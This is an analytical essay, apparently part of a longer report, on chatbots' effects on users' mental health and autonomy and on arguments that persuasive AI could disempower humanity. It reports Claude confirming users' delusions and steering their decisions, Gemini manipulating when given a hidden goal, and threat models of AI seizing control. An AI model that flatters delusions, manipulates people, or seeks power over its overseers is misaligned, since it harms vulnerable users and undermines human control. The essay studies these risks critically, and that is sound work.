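According to surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 16% of American adults have used AI for social companionship and 24% have used chatbots for mental health, while about 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Estimates for American teenagers range from 13% who use it for emotional support to 52% who regularly use it for companionship. This gap is probably due more to what the surveys counted as companionship than to differences among the teenagers.

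### What the developers count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, 0.15% wrote messages with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed so attached to the chatbot that their health or relationships might suffer. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some may be in more than one group.

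Users already had most of these troubles before they turned to a chatbot, so the figures don't measure how many people chatbots have harmed. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. A helpline would record a far higher proportion of suicidal callers without having caused their distress. The estimate of emotional attachment comes closer to measuring an effect of the chatbot, since the attachment is to ChatGPT itself, although a person may become attached because other relationships have already failed.

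These counts come from software, which has difficulty counting rare conditions accurately. For example, a detector might find 90% of users with signs of psychosis and wrongly flag only one in 1,000 of the rest. Among a million users, 700 of whom show such signs, it would flag 630 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so most of the people it flagged would be false alarms. Software is also likely to miss some suicidal people, because they never say they are suicidal or say it in words the software doesn't recognise. Moore and colleagues, who had to discard many of their own model's reports, recommend caution about any proportion based on automatic labels.

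A distress count also leaves out what the chatbot replied and what the person did next. The 9.9% figure comes from people whom the researchers chose because their conversations had gone badly, so it can't be applied to the 1.2 million cases to estimate how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm.

Anthropic has published a broader figure. It classes 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", which covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Many of these conversations are presumably about how to word a difficult message to a colleague. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. If those records also covered what happened to people over the following months, researchers could compare distressed users who got a good reply with similar users who got a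 bad one.

### People who say a chatbot helped

Some users credit chatbots with saving them. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, the app on which Chail created Sarai, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their statements are weak evidence of the app's effect, much like the accounts of people who say a chatbot made them ill, because the students chose to use the app, nobody knows what they would have done without it, and suicidal thoughts often pass.

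The evidence is firmer for chatbots built for treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, in which symptoms improved significantly more among people who used a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which may exaggerate the difference, and the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. But the trial does show that talking to a chatbot can help people who are unwell.

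These benefits make it harder to decide what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide. The Raines say OpenAI removed a protocol that automatically ended such conversations and should have kept it. Yet Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about suicidal thoughts if the listener responds with care. A chatbot that ended every such conversation could not have encouraged anyone to go further, but it would also have cut off any of the 30 students who told it how they felt.

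## Loss of autonomy in everyday conversations

The lawsuits and delusion logs come from people whose trouble was serious enough for someone to notice. Testing whether chatbots weaken the judgment of ordinary users requires a sample of ordinary conversations, which few people outside the companies can get. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1,499,397 conversations picked at random from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the public website for Anthropic's chatbot.

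Autonomy is too broad to measure directly, so researchers broke it into parts. By their definition, an AI disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgments that aren't her own, or leads her to act against her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her, wrongly, that the site is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

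Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not her own, or act against her values. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Even a good doctor, who doesn't disempower patients, has the potential to do so because doctors control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their illnesses.

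### How a model rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were purely technical or in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that don't disempower anyone by themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic published the rates of severe cases, and the last column shows them as rounded numbers per million conversations.

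| What the model rated | Example of a severe case | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 760 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 3,300 |
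| Attachment (amplifying) | The user doesn't know who she is without the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 830 |
| Reliance (amplifying) | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits completely to the AI's wisdom | 1 in 3,900 | 260 |

Moderate cases were several times more common, and their ranking was different. Distorted actions were the most common, at about 8,800 per million, and distorted beliefs were the least common, at about 4,100.

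To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of distorted belief as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 760. In a separate test, the small model made errors in the other direction, wrongly removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

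Some of the mistakes are obvious. For example, the authority projection category was meant for users who treated Claude as their superior, but it also included users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement, which seems right. The orders of magnitude in the table are probably more reliable than the exact figures.

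### What happened in these conversations

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. (Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5% for relationships and doesn't explain the difference.) The rate was below 1% for software development, the topic of about 40% of all conversations.

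To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading the conversations themselves. In some of the severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" when users said that they were prophets, or that relatives and intelligence agencies were working together to stalk them. Claude agreed with users' false beliefs much more often than it invented facts. Other users asked what to say at every step of a romance, and Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before sending.

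Most of these users asked for the kind of response they got. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment, and Claude as complying instead of encouraging them to decide for themselves. This doesn't fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because there was no secret goal and the users could see what Claude was doing. It is closer to sycophancy, although a user can also hand over a decision to a chatbot that never flatters her.

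All four amplifying factors were associated with higher disempowerment potential, which mostly rose with the severity of the factor. However, the same model rated both the factors and the potential, and it may have rated the potential higher when the user was obviously distressed.

### Users who acted and regretted it

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualised" disempowerment, meaning cases in which the user's own words suggested that potential disempowerment had actually occurred. They found signs of it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments.

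The two figures depend on different tests. The 480 users counted for beliefs only had to say that Claude had convinced them of something false, so some may not have acted on it. According to the summaries, others ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of them still believed what Claude had told them.

To count under actions, a user had to have done something because of Claude and then regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Several of these messages led to a quarrel or a rejection. The test also covered people who regretted only that they kept using Claude, so not all of the 180 cases involve a message or a decision.

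These cases are the closest the study comes to outcome harm. The researchers think they probably undercounted them, because people who later regret a message may never tell Claude. The count may also be too high. Cases of actualised false belief made up about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, so wrongly flagging one in ten of those conversations would account for every case. The researchers checked these ratings against only a handful of examples.

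### Higher approval and a rise over time

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers applied the same method to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

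The new models may have contributed to the rise, but it took months, and a change in the model alone would probably have had an immediate effect. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss private matters. Or the mix of ratings may have changed, because a model that writes better code gets fewer complaints about code, which leaves a larger share of ratings for everything else. A change in the mix can't be the whole explanation, since the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The data don't show how much each of these factors mattered, or whether the rate also rose among users who never rate anything.

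Conversations with at least moderate potential also got more thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. If developers train models on such ratings, they may be rewarding the behaviour. But timing may explain part of the gap. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and the affected conversations were more common in the later months. They could therefore have a higher approval rate than the average for the whole period even if users liked them no better than other conversations from the same month.

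Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, as expected, since regret was part of how these cases were defined. Approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, so thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of error.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. They had it choose between replies to 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over from the user. The model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the disempowering replies, so training a chatbot with it would probably not change the problem much.

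### Why the rates don't carry over to other chatbots

At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The researchers offer this as an illustration and assume that its users and answers resemble Claude's.

Differences in what people talk about could change the result a great deal. Fewer than 8% of Claude.ai conversations concern relationships and lifestyle, so at a rate of 8% they produce at most 6,400 cases of moderate or severe potential per million conversations. On a companion app where half the conversations were about relationships, the figure would be

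$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.08 = 40{,}000$$

even if the app's chatbot behaved exactly like Claude. If it were more flattering, the figure would be higher. The rates also describe particular models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which handled about 62% of conversations that week.

Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. A thousand severe conversations might come from a thousand people who had one each, or from ten people who talk to Claude all day. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't distinguish these cases, or see whether someone who asked Claude about her marriage in December had stopped asking anyone else by March. For the same reason, their figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's estimates of distress, which count users per week.

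Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in low numbers, and a Claude model rated Claude's own answers. The other two had helped write the paper that proposed gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their institutions step by step, so they had some reason to expect a problem. Anthropic did publish unflattering results. The researchers also released their rating instructions, so another company could run the same test on its own chatbot.

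### When it is reasonable to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is often sensible, but their method has trouble telling good deference from bad. In one of their examples of severe distortion, a user believes that their husband is a narcissist and a poisoner, and the AI encourages the user to leave at once. That may be excellent advice if the user is right, but it feeds a delusion if the user is wrong. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, which a model can't check when it has only the user's side of the story.

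The difference between a disempowering reply and one that isn't can be small. In one invented conversation from the test of the preference model, a tired user who hasn't eaten all day asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows best, and asks what sounds doable. The researchers' grading model classed only the first as disempowering. Many people in that position would prefer the first reply, and it's hard to see what they would lose.

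The study also doesn't compare Claude with other sources of advice. Friends tell each other to block a boyfriend, help write the message, and agree too readily that a boss is terrible. People can also frighten themselves by typing their symptoms into a search engine. A model rating a million conversations between friends might find more than 760 severe cases or far fewer, but nobody has done this. Without such a figure, the study can't show how much disempowerment Claude adds.

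Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. The result is some evidence against the fear that following such advice usually leaves people worse off.

### Working without the AI

Even good advice could do harm in the long run if people who rely on it became worse at deciding for themselves. The best evidence on this comes from schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had it did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took without it. The paper's own study draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent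 on problems and what they learned from them. The study did not randomly assign students, so it is weaker evidence about the cause, but it shows them working as they normally do.

The effect may begin within a single session. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with an AI's help. The researchers then took the AI away. On the last three questions, the people who had lost it skipped more questions and got 76% right, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. Three questions asked immediately afterwards are too little evidence to treat this as a general consequence of solving problems with AI, as the paper does, especially since some people may just have been annoyed at losing their helper.

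Professionals may be affected too. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. The survey can't show whether AI use caused the difference, because people who dislike working things out may use AI more.

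A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their writing and in their own views.

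A person can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer find her way by the stars is not disempowered by this definition. Reading comprehension and the ability to notice when an AI is wrong are plausibly skills that people need in this sense, but long division probably isn't. None of these experiments tested whether people went on to make worse decisions about their own lives.

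Bengio and colleagues point out that there is little long-term research and that researchers don't agree on how to define autonomy when people use AI. Some employers could learn more from "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too heavily on an AI system. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that many small losses of judgment might add up until people could no longer oversee AI or hold institutions to account, and they say nobody yet has a way to measure this.

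## The argument that persuasive AI threatens civilisation

Nobody can yet measure whether small losses of judgment accumulate, but several writers argue that AI's influence could lead humanity to lose control of its own future. They disagree about how this would happen and how quickly.

In a 2023 essay for The Economist, Harari warned that AI can now form close relationships with millions of people, and argued that such relationships are the most effective way to change people's minds. One of his examples was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but was struck that Lemoine would risk a well-paid job for a chatbot.

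Altman wrote on X in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Taken literally, superhuman persuasion could mean only a narrow lead over the best human persuaders. The more alarming possibility is superpersuasion, a hypothesised ability to persuade so much better than the best humans that ordinary resistance fails. Hinton seems to have something like this in mind. Krook (2025) reports in *When Autonomy Breaks* that Hinton compares a future AI talking to people with an adult talking to a three-year-old, whom the adult can get to do almost anything.

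The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg worries about what he calls the "manipulation problem". A conversational AI can try one approach to persuading someone, observe the reaction, adjust and try again. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) adds that once assistants seem smarter than their users on nearly every subject, many people may defer to them blindly.

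In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) is more cautious. She thinks the threat from persuasion is perhaps a tenth as large as the standard AI threat, in which an AI with the wrong goals seeks power. Her worst case is a world of stable dictatorships, or of groups so isolated by their own ideologies that they can no longer cooperate.

Two other accounts describe a slow decline. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that control. Krook believes people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests, because they would have less and less reason to decide anything themselves.

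"Threatens civilisation" can mean several things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it. Most arguments about persuasion concern permanent disempowerment.

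### A sudden loss of control

The argument that persuasive AI could abruptly threaten civilisation has five premises: AI becomes far more persuasive than any human; it reaches most people, or the few whose decisions matter most; its aims, or those of whoever controls it, conflict with theirs; their defences fail; and nobody can undo the result.

The conclusion needs all five. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be

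$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. At 80% each it would be 33%, and at 20% each it would be about 0.03%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so a person's overall estimate depends heavily on guesses. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest.

| Premise | What would count against it | Can anyone check now? |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more persuasive than any human | Newer models stop gaining on the best human persuaders | Yes, with each new model |
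| It reaches most people or the decisive few | People seldom discuss important decisions with AI, or routinely check its advice elsewhere | Partly, because companies hold most of the records |
| Its aims or its controllers' aims conflict with theirs | Independent audits find no hidden goal or consistent slant in widely used assistants | Partly, because an audit could miss a well-hidden goal |
| Defences fail | People become harder to persuade with repeated exposure, or a second AI reliably undoes the first one's influence | Yes, in long trials |
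| Nobody can undo the result | Beliefs recover after contact ends, and people reverse decisions they made under AI's influence | Partly, because trials can follow beliefs but not the fate of a whole society |

### From beating experts to superpersuasion

AI shifted opinions by about four points more than coached debating champions did. That is impressive but far short of what Hinton describes. Barnes proposes a more relevant test of "highly competent persuasion". Researchers warn a person that an AI may lie and use fake videos, then let them talk with it for as long as they like. The AI passes if the person has about a 50% chance of coming to trust it over other sources of information for the next few days. Instead of testing this, the large experiments mostly measured how far people moved on policy questions, which requires much less trust.

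AI seems to have won those contests mainly by supplying more information, which suggests that its persuasiveness has a limit, because people can read only so fast and most cases have only a few good arguments. Persuasiveness also rises slowly with model size. The AI Security Institute study estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points. At that rate, another 20 points would take about three trillion times as much computing power.

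However, better training has improved AI's persuasiveness more than increasing model size has, and the experiments haven't shown a limit to this improvement. But they also give little reason to think AI is close to passing Barnes's test.

Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect a limit on persuasion. For many thousands of years, people who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who weren't, so strangers shouldn't be able to change our important decisions in a short conversation. She also notes that past attempts to develop extreme methods of persuasion had little success. One was MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, though her impression is that it was not very carefully run.

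But evolution prepared us for other people, who get tired and can hold only one conversation at a time. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice chats at $20 an hour, far more than any human persuader could have in a lifetime. Her evolutionary argument also applies only to short conversations with people we don't trust. A spouse can influence someone a great deal over years, and Barnes expects the same might be true of an AI companion. She would call such a companion "moderately competent" at persuasion if, after some months, it had about an even chance of influencing someone's opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.

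An AI that influences people through intimacy seems a more plausible danger than one that can talk anyone into anything. Researchers could test this by giving people AI companions for six months and randomly assigning each companion a mild opinion on something harmless, such as whether the person's town should plant more trees. If the companions changed people's opinions no more than a leaflet would, Harari's argument about intimacy would be much weaker.

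### Would a small advantage be enough?

Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon each took control of a country with no more than human powers of persuasion. An AI that was only slightly more persuasive might therefore be dangerous if it could also work without rest and back hundreds of ambitious people at once, dropping those who failed. It might not need to be cleverer than the people it worked with, because a likeable AI that helped a few talented people trust one another could achieve a lot through them.

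But those three men are a misleading sample, because most people with similar ambitions failed. The three also benefited from war or political crisis, and they relied on armies and parties that other people had built. An AI could wait for a crisis too, but it would then need patience, planning and judgment as well as persuasive skill.

Barnes thinks that once AI can plan across many areas of life over several months, the main danger is that it will seek power, with persuasion as just one of its tools. Persuasion would therefore be a separate threat only if it arrived earlier. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant. These figures assume about $100 million of dedicated effort, and she calls them "very made-up numbers".

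### Reach and conflicting aims

The objection that persuaders struggle to get attention is weaker for ChatGPT, which already has a huge audience. But people who ask it for recipes won't necessarily let it influence their important decisions.

Requiring several people to approve a decision offers less protection when they all consult the same AI. Suppose a dangerous action needs approval from three officials, and an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of them. If they decide independently, the chance of persuading all three is one in a million. If they all rely on the same assistant for advice, they may make the same mistake, and the chance could be much closer to 1%.

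The third premise is that an AI that reached everyone would steer them towards some things they wouldn't choose after careful thought. It would do less harm if it didn't. Conflicts of interest between people and an AI's controllers are easy to imagine, since companies want customers to spend more and governments want to stay in power. But these conflicts are usually partial. A company that wants its users to keep paying, for example, has little reason to want society to collapse.

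The evidence that AI would develop harmful aims of its own is less direct. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most goals a system might have, the best strategy favours situations that leave more options open. Critics reply that "most" depends on an assumption about how likely each goal is, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) accepts this criticism. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. Gemini used more manipulative tactics when researchers gave it a hidden goal, but this doesn't show that it would develop such a goal on its own.

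### Rival AIs and people who adapt

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could also act as an "epistemic backstop", protecting their users from some forms of manipulation and deception. The conspiracy study provides some experimental support for this, since a second chatbot more than reversed the effect of the first.

However, that chatbot had a captive audience. Suppose two equally persuasive AIs argue opposite sides of an issue, and each moves anyone who hears it alone by 10 points. Out of 100 people, forty hear both and don't move, thirty hear only the first, and thirty only the second. The average opinion stays the same, but the two groups that heard only one AI, which began in the same place, are now 20 points apart. Barnes fears that persuasive AI would encourage this kind of separation, because people afraid of manipulation by other groups'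 AI would listen only to their own.

Rival AIs could stop any one persuader from winning over everyone, but they could also make it harder for people to agree. This protection would be weaker if one company supplied most people's assistants.

People may also learn to resist. Barnes points out that fake photographs have long existed without causing much harm, and that past fears of a collapse in public understanding have mostly been wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, though they may have been different to begin with. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists reactance, the tendency to push back when we feel that someone is limiting our freedom, among the social forces that could change AI's course.

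Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies develop "cultural antibodies" to new technologies, as they did to spam, but they fear that AI will create new threats faster than people can adapt. People also learn best from mistakes they notice, so they will probably adapt better to fraud than to the slow influence of a trusted AI companion.

### Could people recover?

Most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation disappears within months. Barnes argues that an AI can still have a lasting influence if people trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

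Suppose that each weekly conversation moves someone by 5 points and that 80% of any accumulated effect survives until the following week. After many weeks, the total effect approaches

$$\frac{5}{1-0.8} = 25 \text{ points}$$

If the conversations then stop, fewer than 3 points remain after ten weeks. These figures are invented, but if repeated effects add up this way, the influence could be large yet reversible.

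The effects of persuasion are harder to reverse if people act on their beliefs while the influence lasts, for example by electing a government that then abolishes elections. Even that government may not last, because dictators depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can stop cooperating. A dictatorship created through persuasive AI would be much harder to remove if other machines had already replaced those people, so the abrupt argument depends partly on the gradual one.

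### A gradual loss of control

The gradual argument has four premises: people and institutions rely more and more on AI, human judgment and participation weaken, institutions then stop depending on people, and eventually no one can reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. We can buy coffee because we have money, and most of us have money because someone needs our work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up around 60% for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also give people some control, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence, which we hardly notice because we have never lived without it, may matter more.

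Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so ideas that destroyed the communities that held them tended to die out too. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful idea might survive without human believers.

Persuasion contributes to this process, for instance when companies use their growing wealth to build public support for replacing workers. But it isn't essential, because a company can replace its accountants with software without changing anyone's opinion. Evidence about persuasive chatbots therefore supports only part of the gradual argument, and proof that persuasion has narrow limits wouldn't refute it.

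| Premise | What would count against it | Can anyone check now? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance keeps growing | People keep important decisions for themselves even when AI gives better advice | Yes, with surveys and usage records |
| Judgment and participation weaken | People recover lost skills quickly, and heavy users stay as active in public life as before | Yes, in long trials |
| Institutions stop depending on people | Workers' share of income and of tax payments holds steady as AI takes over more tasks | Partly, because most of the predicted change hasn't happened |
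| No one can reverse it | Organisations take decisions back from AI at a bearable cost | Partly, with practice runs |

### Reliance and lost skills

Reliance can grow because AI is useful. Krook cites a study of Waymo's driverless cars, which had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Given figures like these, many people would reasonably let the car drive. Krook worries about what happens when people apply the same reasoning to jobs, partners and votes. They would have to choose between a better life run by AI and a worse one they ran themselves.

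So far, people seem more selective than this suggests. In one survey Krook cites, respondents were willing to use a chatbot for legal advice about property, tax and traffic, but not about divorce. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that individual preferences may not matter much, because a company that insists on human decisions could lose business to one that doesn't. Their reply is convincing for stock trading, where faster traders have an advantage, but less so for marriage, where competition doesn't force people to decide quickly.

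Krook compares life under a very intelligent AI to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, with her father in charge of her money and work. But people can ignore a chatbot's advice, whereas Spears couldn't dismiss her father. The comparison would fit better if employers, banks and courts began to penalise people who refused to follow AI, and Krook does expect institutions to start favouring machines' decisions over people's.

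He also claims that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy. Few people would accept happy slavery, his main example, but many gladly give up smaller choices. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has not lost any freedom she minds losing. The claim is stronger if it concerns losing the ability to take back the choices one has given up.

Some evidence suggests that skills weaken with AI use. Students and doctors have done worse without AI after getting used to it. Krook cites a Microsoft study of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Their work also shifted towards checking and combining its answers. The study relied on self-reports and can't show whether confidence in AI made them think less.

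Checking is a skill too, so the workers may have been changing their skills rather than losing them. That is less reassuring if people can only check work they know how to do. Researchers could test whether any loss is lasting by taking AI away from experienced users for a month and measuring how fast their skills recovered. A quick recovery would count against Krook's fear of a permanent decline, but the finding wouldn't apply to people who had never learned the skills.

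Reliance on AI might also reinforce itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how a person could lose control to an AI that only gives advice, when the AI's influence depends on their past interactions. For example, a man who follows good advice about his car might come to trust the assistant more and then ask it about his pension.

### When institutions no longer need people

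Economies and governments still depend heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it may eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that automation creates. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that higher productivity and new tasks may instead keep up the demand for human workers. Economists can track that demand in wage data, but we can't tell from current figures what will happen if AI becomes much more capable.

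The premise also holds only if institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, a democracy with large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they exist beforehand. Most countries also pay pensions to people who no longer work. Pensioners can vote, however, and an AI-run state might more easily ignore voters if it didn't need human police or soldiers.

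Some versions of the argument move quickly from one step to the next. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that greater delegation weakens human abilities, that weaker abilities make it impossible to challenge AI, and that the loss becomes irreversible. Each step could fail. People who have lost the skill to do a job can still vote to replace whoever does it, just as passengers who can't fly a plane can demand safer airlines.

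### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks these scenarios leave out politics. He argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In his view, people would form movements, fight over AI and change course, responding to what they expected AI to do as well as to what it had done. Just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might force a government to restrict it before it does.

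This is a serious objection, but Jedlička overstates how much the other accounts omit. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it. They answer that a solution in one area can weaken people's control in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who had lost a job. Those people would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

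Their answer explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it must. Before losing their bargaining power, citizens could demand constitutional protection for the payments. But Jedlička expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, which could do great damage even if people kept control.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it. A reliance drill might show that an organisation's staff can't manage without AI, but not that their dependence is permanent, because the organisation could still hire and retrain people.

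### Do individual harms add up?

Many small harms can add up to a large total without threatening civilisation. Smoking kills millions of people every year, yet societies continue to function. If chatbots encouraged delusions in a million people, it would be a public health disaster, but we couldn't conclude from the number alone that humanity was losing control of its future. The harms would also have to combine to produce an effect that they couldn't produce separately.

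Bales suggests a "polycrisis" model, in which AI causes several harms that make one another worse and together lead to catastrophe. Disinformation, for example, could leave people with false beliefs, make them distrust reliable sources and prevent them from agreeing on what to do. A society in that condition might respond badly to a cyberattack or a sudden rise in unemployment. Persuasion would then matter mainly because it weakened the response to other problems.

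He names three ways the combination could end in catastrophe, all of which he calls speculative: a small group gains extreme power, competing AI systems end up making society's main decisions, or AI seizes control of a weakened society. He chooses to focus on what could go wrong, but accepts that harms can sometimes reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter regulation. His paper gives good reason to study these interactions, but it doesn't show how likely they are to end in catastrophe.

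Kasirzadeh also argues that smaller harms could slowly weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have been building up for years. The collapse starts only when a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents and markets crash. People then can't cooperate to restore order, because AI-made propaganda has already made them distrust one another.

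Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier societies collapsed without ending civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but most countries recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also leaves open how much damage would count as a critical threshold. Until someone specifies one, a society that keeps functioning can't count against her hypothesis, because it might not have reached the threshold yet.

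Barnes describes a different mechanism, in which AI helps ideologies persist. Children often drift away from their parents' beliefs, which gives a society a chance to correct its mistakes. If 70% of each generation kept an ideology and nobody else joined, its share of the population would fall to 17% of the original after five generations. If AI tutors and companions raised the retention rate to 98%, the share would fall only to 90% of the original. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a modest influence on each child could have a large effect on a society over a century.

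Shared mistakes are perhaps the easiest of these mechanisms to study. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, most of them cancel out, and the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose everyone follows the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time. Each person is much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

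Real voters' mistakes are never fully independent, because people already share newspapers and friends, so the loss would probably be smaller. Still, a study that measured each person separately would find only an improvement. Researchers could look for the collective effect by having groups vote on a series of factual questions, with some groups using one chatbot, others several different ones, and the rest none.

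## How much evidence law and AI developers require before acting

Experiments like that would take years. In the meantime, lawmakers and AI companies have to choose between the risk of needlessly restricting something useful and the risk of allowing irreversible damage.

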